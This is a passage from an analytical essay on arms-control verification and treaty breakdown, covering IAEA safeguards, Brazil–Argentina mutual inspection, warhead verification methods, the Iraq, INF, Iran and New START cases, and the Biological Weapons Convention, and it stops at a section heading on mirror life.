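Until the 1990s the IAEA mainly checked material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been secretly working on uranium enrichment, partly at a site where the agency was inspecting other buildings. The inspections had covered the declared material properly, but the real danger came from the undeclared work.

The agency's legal mandate already covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the agency began a programme in 1993 to improve its ability to check that a declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can choose to add to its existing one. A state that does so has to tell the agency about much more than its nuclear material, including

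- its uranium mines and the plants that concentrate the ore
- research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where it uses no nuclear material
- factories that make centrifuge parts and other specialised equipment
- exports of such equipment
- every building on a nuclear site.

Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and swipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. A state that wants to hide an enrichment plant now has to keep its account consistent across mining records, trade data, satellite images and dust samples. Nobody can calculate the probability of detection, because nobody knows how many hidden sites there might be or how well a state has concealed them. The IAEA says it can offer credible but not absolute assurance. Proposals for monitoring AI chips, such as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), also distinguish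 between declared and undeclared activity.

The protocol is voluntary, so a state that intends to cheat can decline to sign it, though refusing draws attention. More than 140 states have brought it into force. Brazil and Argentina have not, partly because they regard their own arrangement as sufficient.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina were rivals, mostly under military rule, and each secretly learned to enrich uranium. Neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both considered discriminatory. After civilian governments took over, their presidents began visiting each other's sensitive sites. José Sarney of Brazil toured the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina visited a Brazilian naval enrichment centre the following year.

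In 1991 Argentina and Brazil renounced nuclear explosives and set up the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC. Both countries report their nuclear material to its office in Rio de Janeiro under a common accounting system. The agency sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Most of the inspectors work for their own country's nuclear industry or regulator and inspect part time, so they know what a similar plant at home looks like.

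Mutual inspection gives the job of detecting cheating to the people with the most to fear from it. It also reassures each side that no third power is using the inspectors to collect secrets. But neighbours who share an interest in protecting industrial technology, or a dislike of outside pressure, might be too ready to overlook each other's irregularities. Argentina and Brazil largely answered this objection in December 1991 by signing a further agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which both agencies inspect and each draws its own conclusions.

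The arrangement has lasted more than 30 years, which is good evidence that former rivals can run an inspectorate together. It is weaker evidence that mutual inspection can end a nuclear rivalry, because the presidents had already begun to trust each other and neither country had built a bomb. Two states with deployed arsenals would have far more to hide.

### Protecting secrets during an inspection

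When Brazil opened a centrifuge plant at Resende in the 2000s, it put screens around the machines to protect their design, which it said was valuable. In 2004 the IAEA objected that its inspectors needed a better view. Under the compromise they reached, inspectors could check pipes and connections and measure the uranium going in and out, but could not see the centrifuges in full. They could still check for diversion, because that doesn't require knowing the shape of the rotor.

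Managed access is inspection under rules that shield secrets unrelated to the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets such rules for its challenge inspections, which any member can demand of another. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms, which the inspectors choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve doubts about its compliance in another way. Nobody knows how well this would work in a real dispute, because no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

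Covers do not work when the object that inspectors need to check is itself secret. A future treaty might limit all warheads, including those in storage, and require states to dismantle some of them. Inspectors would then need to confirm that an object entering the dismantling plant was a real warhead and not a dummy, but the owner could not let them see how it was built.

One solution is an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer compares the result with agreed criteria, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002. The hardest part is getting both sides to trust the equipment. The owner fears that the device may secretly record data, and the inspectors fear that it may show green for anything the owner puts in front of it. Each side therefore wants to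 be the last to examine the device.

The two sides also have to agree on what the device should look for. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) distinguishes attribute tests from template tests. An attribute test checks for a few properties that any warhead should have, such as a minimum mass of plutonium with the right mix of isotopes. A well-made fake could have the same properties, and the true values may be secret. A template test compares each object with a warhead that both sides accept as real. It is harder to fool, but useless if the template is a fake. Inspectors could reduce that risk by choosing the template at random from the warheads on deployed missiles, since a state is unlikely to put fakes on them.

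Zero-knowledge methods are template tests that avoid collecting the secret in the first place, so no computer has to hide it. One version works like this:

1. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a bank of detectors. A real warhead lets different numbers through at different points.
2. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a count that makes up the difference. If a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through to a detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the owner loads 700.
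3. After the test, every detector behind a real warhead reads about 1,000. The inspectors see a flat pattern, which tells them nothing about the design.
4. An object with a different shape or composition produces bumps or dips.

The owner might try to cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake, so the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes with which object, including the template. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) calculates that if there are *k* objects and a mismatch escapes notice with probability *b*, a cheating owner succeeds with probability at most 1/*k* + *b*(1 − 1/*k*). When *b* is 5 per cent, this limit is 52.5 per cent with two objects and 14.5 per cent with ten. The method is therefore much better suited to checking warheads in batches than one at a time.

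The experiments so far have been much simpler than inspections at a dismantling plant would be. The 2016 test used cubes of aluminium and steel, about five centimetres across, in place of a warhead, and measured them from one direction with neutrons of a single energy. The 2017 experiment used a beam of photons that makes particular isotopes give off characteristic light, with a foil of secret composition to disguise the result. It could distinguish stand-ins for real warheads from stand-ins for fakes. Neither experiment included a fake that a determined adversary had years to design. Research on detection continues, but the sampling calculation in the 2026 work on orbiting warheads assumes that inspectors never mistake a harmless satellite for a weapon. No arms control treaty has yet used a zero-knowledge check. A treaty negotiated in the next few years would probably have to count objects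 under covers, as New START did, or accept an information barrier.

### How much doubt is acceptable

Better instruments reduce doubt, but governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow offered three inspections a year, while Washington, which had originally asked for about 20, demanded seven. Politics on both sides kept them from closing the gap. Khrushchev believed American negotiators had hinted that three would be enough, and he regarded inspectors as potential spies. President Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where many members thought even seven was too few.

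The inspectors would have visited the sites of unidentified tremors, which the American side had put at 100 a year in 1958 and the Soviet side at 20. If one tremor was a secret test and inspectors chose sites at random, seven visits among 100 tremors would have a 7 per cent chance of finding it, while three visits among 20 would have a 15 per cent chance. The disputed number of tremors therefore mattered more than the disputed number of inspections. Real inspectors would have done better by visiting the most suspicious sites, and a state that tested repeatedly would have run a higher risk of being caught. The governments could have narrowed the technical disagreement by taking measurements together, as the Group of Scientific Experts later did, but they would still have had to decide whether a 15 per cent chance of being caught was enough to deter a state from a single test.

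Daley draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to explain why such disputes are so hard to end. Evidence narrows the argument, because instruments have known limits and evasion has drawbacks, but politicians still choose among the positions it allows. For example, exploding a bomb in a huge underground cavity could muffle a nuclear test, but nobody knew how practical it would be to dig such a cavity in secret, contain the explosion and hide every other sign of it. Opponents of a test ban assumed that a cheat could manage all this, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of being caught, and neither side had to misstate the science to make its case.

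American officials applied a more practical standard to New START, without claiming that they could detect every violation. In 2010 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, told the Senate that Russia would not be able to achieve "militarily significant cheating", because the United States could respond by adding warheads to its own missiles and bombers. On this view, 50 overloaded missiles that went unnoticed for a year would be a political problem but not a military disaster. The standard is sensible for two large arsenals that could each survive an attack, but much too loose for a complete ban.

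Critics of New START still compared its checks unfavourably with those of the 1991 treaty. Some of their concerns were substantive, such as the loss of monitors at Votkinsk, where Russia was still assembling mobile missiles. But an opponent can always ask for one more inspection, and that demand is hard to answer if nobody has said what the inspections are supposed to find. Negotiators can prepare for it by agreeing on the size of violation that matters, the chance of finding it and how soon they need to know, before working out the number of visits. Daley also recommends that a panel trusted by both sides test possible ways of cheating in advance and publish the range of uncertainty. He doubts that this would take the politics out of verification, but it would make it harder for opponents to invent a new engineering dispute whenever an agreement was close.

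## Responding to violations and to the end of a treaty

Once governments have agreed how large a violation would matter, they still have to decide what to do when somebody finds one. Negotiators have four more questions to settle before they sign:

- Who judges evidence that might have an innocent explanation?
- What happens after a finding, and does it happen automatically or only if governments agree?
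- How can a party leave, and how much warning must it give?
- Which obligations end with the agreement, and which continue?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the threat of losing a reward deters cheating. That threat works only if compliance reliably brings the reward. In the 1990s the United States gave Iraq good reason to doubt that compliance would be rewarded, and in 2018 it withdrew Iran's reward while Iran was complying with its agreement.

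### Iraq: disarmament without reassurance

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The IAEA and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, would check the declarations, supervise the destruction and keep monitoring afterwards. The Council would end its ban on Iraqi oil exports once it agreed that Iraq had complied. The Council judged compliance using the inspectors' evidence, so any permanent member could veto lifting the ban.

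By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of nearly 700 tonnes of chemical agent and more than 38,000 chemical munitions, filled and empty. But Iraq had also destroyed weapons in secret in the summer of 1991 and kept poor records, so nobody could fully match what it had made with what remained. Inspectors tracing its imports found that Iraq could not account for tonnes of bacterial growth medium, and in July 1995 it admitted having made biological agents. It admitted much more the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

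Coe and Vaynman credit the defection with exposing what Iraq was still hiding, but this understates the inspectors' role. They are more persuasive about the effect on American intelligence. Iraq had hidden its earlier programmes so well that analysts were not surprised by the lack of evidence for new ones, and their later estimates that Iraq was still seeking such weapons rested almost entirely on presumption.

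Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors because the sites they most needed to see were also central to Saddam's personal security. The Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes, also ran his security. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that Saddam and his officials discussed this danger on tapes captured after the invasion, and that nearly all the obstructed visits involved such sites. A few American analysts suspected that Iraq was protecting Saddam, but senior officials took the obstruction as proof of hidden weapons.

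Iraq also had little to gain from full compliance. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. In December 1998 the inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and inspections did not resume for almost four years.

The last round of inspections in Iraq casts doubt on Coe and Vaynman's argument that, without the transparency–security trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and there would have been no war. From November 2002 Iraq let inspectors into the palaces. They carried out more than 700 inspections, had about 70 missiles destroyed for exceeding the range limit, and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. The United States and its allies still invaded in March 2003. Better design could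 have kept intelligence officers out of the inspection teams and tied the lifting of specific sanctions to specific verified steps, but neither measure would have satisfied a government that had decided to replace the regime.

### The INF Treaty: a dispute without a judge

The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles permanently, but its inspections ended in May 2001. After that, either government could call a meeting of the joint Special Verification Commission to discuss its suspicions. The commission had no outside members and no means of deciding a dispute, and the treaty listed no penalties. A party could leave on six months' notice.

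In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range, and later identified the missile as the 9M729. The evidence was hard to present because the treaty let a party test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. American officials explained in November 2018 that Russia had flown the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired it over shorter distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile of forbidden range.

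Russia denied this and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. It also complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling either complaint. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's launcher and canister, but the Americans stayed away, saying that a display could not show how far the missile flew. Experts could have learned more by measuring its fuel tank and engine, but by then neither side had the right to demand such measurements.

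The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. The Federation of American Scientists points out that 16 days later the United States tested a missile the treaty would have forbidden. The test used the same family of launcher that Russia had complained about in Romania, which gave the Russian complaint some belated support.

Leaving the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was an odd way for the United States to punish Russia, because it freed Russia to openly deploy the missile it had built in secret. Leaving made more sense as a response to China, which had never joined the treaty and had many hundreds of missiles in the forbidden range. President Donald Trump cited both countries when he announced the decision, so we cannot tell whether Russian compliance alone would have saved the treaty. But the effects of destroying the old missiles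 outlasted the treaty. The US Army did not send a new launcher for missiles of this range abroad until 2024.

### Iran: a penalty for one side only

In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. For 15 years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. The agreement also limited its centrifuges. American officials estimated that together these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The IAEA would monitor the manufacture of centrifuge parts for 20 years and the supply of uranium concentrate for 25. To cheat, Iran would have needed secret sources of centrifuge parts and uranium concentrate as well as a secret plant.

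The negotiators also set deadlines for disputes over access to a suspicious site:

1. Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to agree on access.
2. A commission of the eight parties then had seven days to decide, with five votes enough.
3. Iran had three days to carry out the decision.

The three Western European members, the European Union and the United States had five votes between them, so Iran could not block access even with Russian and Chinese support.

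If Iran broke the agreement, another party could take the matter to the Security Council after about 35 days of talks. UN sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This mechanism, called snapback, reversed the usual effect of a veto, since one Western member could bring the sanctions back and Russia could not stop it. The procedure took about 65 days, well under the year Iran would have needed for a breakout, though sanctions usually take longer than that to hurt an economy.

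Iran had no comparable remedy against the other side. Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. Iran could respond only by ceasing to comply, which it did in stages from 2019. In February 2021 it ended the extra monitoring, and two months later it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. Britain, France and Germany did not use snapback until August 2025, weeks before their right to do so expired.

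By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Nuclear sites were targeted again in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

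The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first bombing began. That stock contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten of the agency's significant quantities. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In November 2026 four Western governments complained that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning its unbroken record of where the material was. Inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium again, because switching the cameras back on would not fill the gap in that record.

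Iran's representative at the IAEA, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster). He is right that the United States left the nuclear deal first and that bombing ended the remaining inspections at the sites it hit, but Iran had been reducing access since 2021. The trade-off between transparency and security is now about as severe as it can be, because an inspector who located the uranium might also reveal its location to an attacker.

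### New START: suspension, then expiry

New START, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), had a term of ten years and allowed an extension of no more than five. A party could leave on three months' notice if it explained which extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". A Bilateral Consultative Commission would deal with disputes. The treaty did not mention suspension and set no penalties.

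The two governments agreed to halt inspections in 2020 and never resumed them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. From 2022 Russia refused to admit inspectors or convene the commission, and in February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) gives his reasons as British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Neither reason concerned American compliance with the treaty. Russia stopped sending data and notifications but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

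The United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. It stopped sending its own data in March and its notifications in June. This response was proportionate and avoided giving Russia information without getting any in return, but it left both sides knowing less.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) shows how much doubt resulted. The department was highly confident that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it thought Russia had probably been close to 1,550 deployed warheads for much of the year and might at times have slightly exceeded that number. It therefore could not certify compliance, though it did not consider the breaches a threat to national security. A few extra warheads would not have been militarily significant by the standard Robert Gates set in 2010. The department's estimate was much the same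 a year later, according to CBS News.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, at the end of the only extension its terms allowed. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing the limits informally for another year. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered. Trump said he wanted a better treaty, and American officials said it should include China and cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refused to join talks on reductions.

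When New START ended, its monitoring rules and definitions lapsed along with its numerical limits. The treaty had forbidden each side to interfere with the other's satellites and other national technical means, or to hide weapons from them. Lewis and Stein (2026) point out in their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* that without the definitions, each government can decide for itself what counts as a deployed weapon. The end of the treaty also affected oversight in Washington. NTI notes that while the treaty was in force, the executive branch had to warn the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits, and certify each year that American satellites could monitor Russia well enough. NTI wants Congress to write such duties into the annual defence bill.

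Some duties can continue after a treaty is suspended or ends if governments put them in a separate agreement. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would keep announcing its missile launches under a 1988 agreement that did not depend on the treaty.

### What has followed New START

The treaty has no replacement. In February 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would observe the old limits as long as the United States did. News reports described an informal six-month understanding to the same effect, but a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, denied knowing of any "gentlemen's agreement" (*State Department Official*, a report by Antiwar.com).

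On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long. DeCamp (2026) adds in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* that there was no sign of either country deploying extra warheads or launchers. Without inspectors, this is much more reassuring about launchers than about warheads. Three weeks later Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, saw no preconditions for resuming dialogue with Washington (RIA Novosti, *Рябков*, 2026).

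On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The declaration sets no limits on weapons and no timetable for the dialogue. Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

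The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well, but that the summit might bring detailed discussion closer (Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026)). Still, the declaration is the first sign that China might discuss nuclear risks in this format. Risk reduction is also easier to start with than cuts, because China would not have to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

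### Why agreements break down

Treaty design can do more about **cheating** than about the other causes. The INF Treaty could have kept some inspection rights for as long as the ban lasted and required a joint technical examination within a fixed time after a complaint. Neither provision would have forced Russia to give up the missile, but they would have shortened the argument and given allies better evidence.

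A changed balance of power makes a once acceptable limit look like a bad bargain. An American official told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that Russia's lead in tactical nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit, was an "intolerable disadvantage". Regular reviews and adjustable ceilings can help if both governments still want some limit.

**A third power outside the deal** causes a similar problem, but the two parties cannot solve it between themselves. China's growing arsenal weakened American support for both the INF Treaty and New START, and Moscow wants any successor treaty to include Britain and France. Drafters can let the parties raise a ceiling together if an outsider's arsenal passes a stated size. That would keep the definitions and inspections in place but permit more weapons.

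**Domestic reversal** ended American participation in the Iran deal. A treaty approved by the Senate is only slightly harder to abandon than a political commitment like the one President Barack Obama made, since presidents withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019. An agreement is probably better protected if it benefits both sides early. American companies gained little from trade with Iran, so few had a reason to defend the deal.

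Treaty design can do very little to keep verification going during a war. Inspectors cannot work under bombing, and a state will not show its bases to a country that is arming its enemy. Drafters can at least separate the least sensitive exchanges, such as launch notifications, from the rest so that those exchanges might continue.

Most of these agreements ended for more than one reason. A war, a third power and a dispute over weapons the treaty did not cover all contributed to the end of New START, and clearer compliance rules would probably not have kept it in force.

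### The case against arms control

Sceptics think that better clauses will not solve the problem. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control "must fail" between hostile states. He reasoned that rivals reach agreements when better relations have made them less necessary, and break them when relations worsen and they need them most. Dodge (2026) develops the argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank. Dodge says the United States keeps treaties to the letter while its adversaries ignore any terms that become inconvenient. In a foreword, Keith Payne, the institute's co-founder, adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

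The INF case supports them fairly well. Russia deployed the missile during the five years between the public accusation and the American exit, and Washington did not impose trade restrictions on the missile's manufacturer until December 2017. Russia was also able to stop inspections under New START with few immediate consequences.

Dodge also points out that the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 did not set off the arms build-up that the treaty's defenders had predicted. Instead, the United States and Russia signed a treaty that reduced their offensive forces. But the harm may have come later. The Congressional Research Service notes that Russia has since developed new nuclear delivery systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, which Putin has said are meant to counter American missile defences.

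Gray's claim is too strong in other respects. Russia kept sending New START data and notifications for a year after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while the United States was arming Ukraine. Inspectors worked for nine of the treaty's fifteen years, and the two sides exchanged data for twelve. The State Department told Congress that these measures supplied information about Russian warheads that satellites and other national technical means could not provide on their own. When Russia stopped sending data, American analysts still had its last declaration as a baseline, though it was going out of date. Without such data, planners on each side tend to assume the worst about the other's forces and buy weapons accordingly.

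Officials also learned how to settle smaller problems, as the experts did at Votkinsk in 1990. That experience did not stop Russia from suspending the treaty, and it fades as the people who have it retire. The sceptics are right that an agreement cannot make a hostile government friendly. But a treaty that works for twelve years and then fails still gives both sides better information during those years than they would have had without a treaty.

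Dodge recommends appointing a "red team" to challenge the government's assumptions before and during negotiations. This advice is useful whichever side is right, because even supporters of a treaty need somebody to ask how the other party would exploit it.

### Comparing exit terms

| Agreement | How long the limits last | Notice before leaving | Penalty for a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council demands on Iraq | No end date | None, since the Council imposed them | Sanctions continue |
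| INF Treaty | Indefinitely | Six months | None stated |
| Iran deal | Mostly 10 to 15 years, with some monitoring for up to 25 | None stated | UN sanctions return unless the Council votes otherwise |
| New START | Ten years, plus up to five | Three months | None stated |

A fixed expiry date makes a treaty easier for a cautious government to sign and gives both sides an occasion to update the terms. But the limits then end even if everybody has complied, and a government that wants to escape them only has to wait. A safer rule would renew the treaty automatically every few years unless a party objected. Some legislatures would dislike this because it would reduce their say over renewal.

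Notice periods should depend on how quickly a departing state could do what the treaty prohibited. Suppose it needs six months to deploy new weapons and has to give three months' notice. Its rival gets six months' warning if the state may prepare during the notice period, and nine if it may not and inspections continue until the last day. New START's three months offered little protection, because both countries kept spare warheads in storage and could load some of them fairly quickly. Treaties that require states to destroy weapons, as the INF Treaty did, give a longer warning than any notice clause, since the departing state has to build the weapons again.

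Automatic penalties avoid vetoes and hesitation, but they make a false alarm more harmful. They can also be so severe that governments are reluctant to use them. Snapback would have restored all UN sanctions on Iran at once, and for six years the Europeans preferred to tolerate its breaches and keep some influence. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would be more credible. For example, a late declaration might bring extra inspections, and a refused inspection might delay the next payment or delivery. The other side needs matching obligations. If it fails to lift a sanction on time, the inspected state should be able to pause a specified part of its reductions while the inspectors stay.

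## Applying these mechanisms to dangerous biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has outlasted the INF Treaty, the Iran deal and New START, partly because it requires so little of its members. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly 190 states have joined, and it has never required any of them to admit an inspector. Missiles require factories and silos, and making nuclear bomb material requires large plants, but a biological weapons programme could occupy part of a vaccine plant or a university building.

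### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Because the ban is defined by purpose rather than by a list of organisms, it has not gone out of date as biology has changed. But the same culture can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons laboratory, so an inspector would have to judge what its owner meant to do with it.

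Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968, and its early drafts would have had the UN investigate alleged attacks. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme, which his advisers considered of little military use. Because the United States had already given up the weapons, it stood to gain from a ban even if nobody could verify compliance. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Under the final treaty, a suspicious member can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, American officials thought a country would gain too little by cheating to justify much monitoring.

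The Soviet leadership thought otherwise, and in 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines and also developed biological weapons. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. The civilian work gave Biopreparat a reason to buy equipment and recruit biologists, and made its buildings look ordinary from above.

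In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet account plausible, and nobody from outside could examine the site. The argument lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Vladimir Pasechnik, the defector who did most to reveal the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad until he fled to Britain in 1989.

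British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, and a Soviet team toured American sites that December. In September 1992 the British, American and Russian governments agreed on further visits to non-military sites, with the right to take samples and interview staff. Visits to military laboratories were to follow once the governments had settled the rules. Western teams visited more Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites including plants owned by the American drug company Pfizer.

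Russia, the United States and Britain never agreed on rules for visits to military laboratories. Russia wanted equal access in return, while the other two wanted a full account of the Soviet biological weapons programme first. The visits had stopped by the mid-1990s, and Western experts had not entered Russia's main military biological laboratories. The US State Department has said in its compliance reports since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

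### The protocol of 2001

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have added an inspectorate. The 2001 draft, about 200 pages long, would have required members to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other laboratories, accept a limited number of randomly chosen visits, and submit to an investigation if enough members of an executive council supported it.

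The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that visits would miss a determined cheat while exposing biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. Other governments also had reservations, and the American refusal spared them from defending their own. That September *The New York Times* revealed that the United States had secretly built a small germ-production plant to learn what terrorists could do. American officials considered this legitimate defence, but an inspector who found the plant could easily have taken it for a violation.

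A hypothetical example shows how serious that problem is. A country has 2,000 suitable laboratories, one of which is making weapons, and inspectors visit 100 at random each year. They have a 5 per cent chance of visiting the weapons laboratory in any year. If they would recognise its purpose on 30 per cent of visits, their chance of discovering it is 1.5 per cent a year. If they also wrongly suspect 2 per cent of the other laboratories they visit, they will raise about two false alarms a year, and less than 1 per cent of all alarms will be correct.

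The odds improve greatly if intelligence can first narrow the search to 20 laboratories that include the guilty one. Inspectors who visited all 20 would have a 30 per cent chance of discovering the weapons work, and about 44 per cent of alarms would be correct. This favours investigations prompted by specific evidence over random visits. Supporters of the protocol could answer that even random visits would have made a cover story harder to maintain, since staff, records and equipment must be consistent with it.

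Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone of their grid, where military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread. It is hard to dispute that the uses look alike. The claim that the technology is widespread is as debatable as their coding of chemicals, because armies have used biological weapons even less than chemical ones. Quantity may better explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections and the Biological Weapons Convention does not. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, so inspectors can look for large plants and missing raw materials. Biology has no equivalent of the IAEA's 8-kilogram threshold for plutonium, because living organisms multiply.

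### The working group in 2026

Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but only a little more than half take part, and nobody checks the contents. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged biological attack without asking the Security Council, but this power does not cover secret development or stockpiling.

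In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group covers seven areas, including verification, scientific developments and help for states under attack, and is due to report to a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the group's ninth session, in August. Delegates made progress on plans for a body to advise members about new science, including how often it would report. They remained divided over transfer controls, because some states want easier access to biological materials and equipment while others want to keep the right to refuse exports. The group had five negotiating days left after the session.

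UN Secretary-General António Guterres pointed out in a message to the group's meeting in December that the convention still has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would pioneer an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, but he did not explain what data it would use. Software might help analysts choose which sites to question, but it would not give them the right to enter those sites.

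A scientific advisory body seems the most attainable result, since it would not have to inspect or accuse anyone. It would have a wide range of threats to advise on. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Khotcholava (2026) argues that the convention's members should also prepare for attacks on agriculture and on materials and equipment.

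### Asilomar

Biologists had meanwhile tried to govern part of their field themselves. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a few lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

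They agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, such as secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few kinds of experiment would have to wait. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the conclusions into rules for its grantees. It relaxed them over the following years as the early fears proved exaggerated.

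The moratorium was short, few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most of them depended on public grants. Many participants also expected politicians to write stricter rules if scientists did nothing. The arrangement dealt well with accidents by careful researchers but did not cover deliberate misuse, even though the Soviet Union was then building Biopreparat to apply the same techniques to weapons. The NIH rules also did not bind private companies, though most followed them voluntarily.

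### Mirror life

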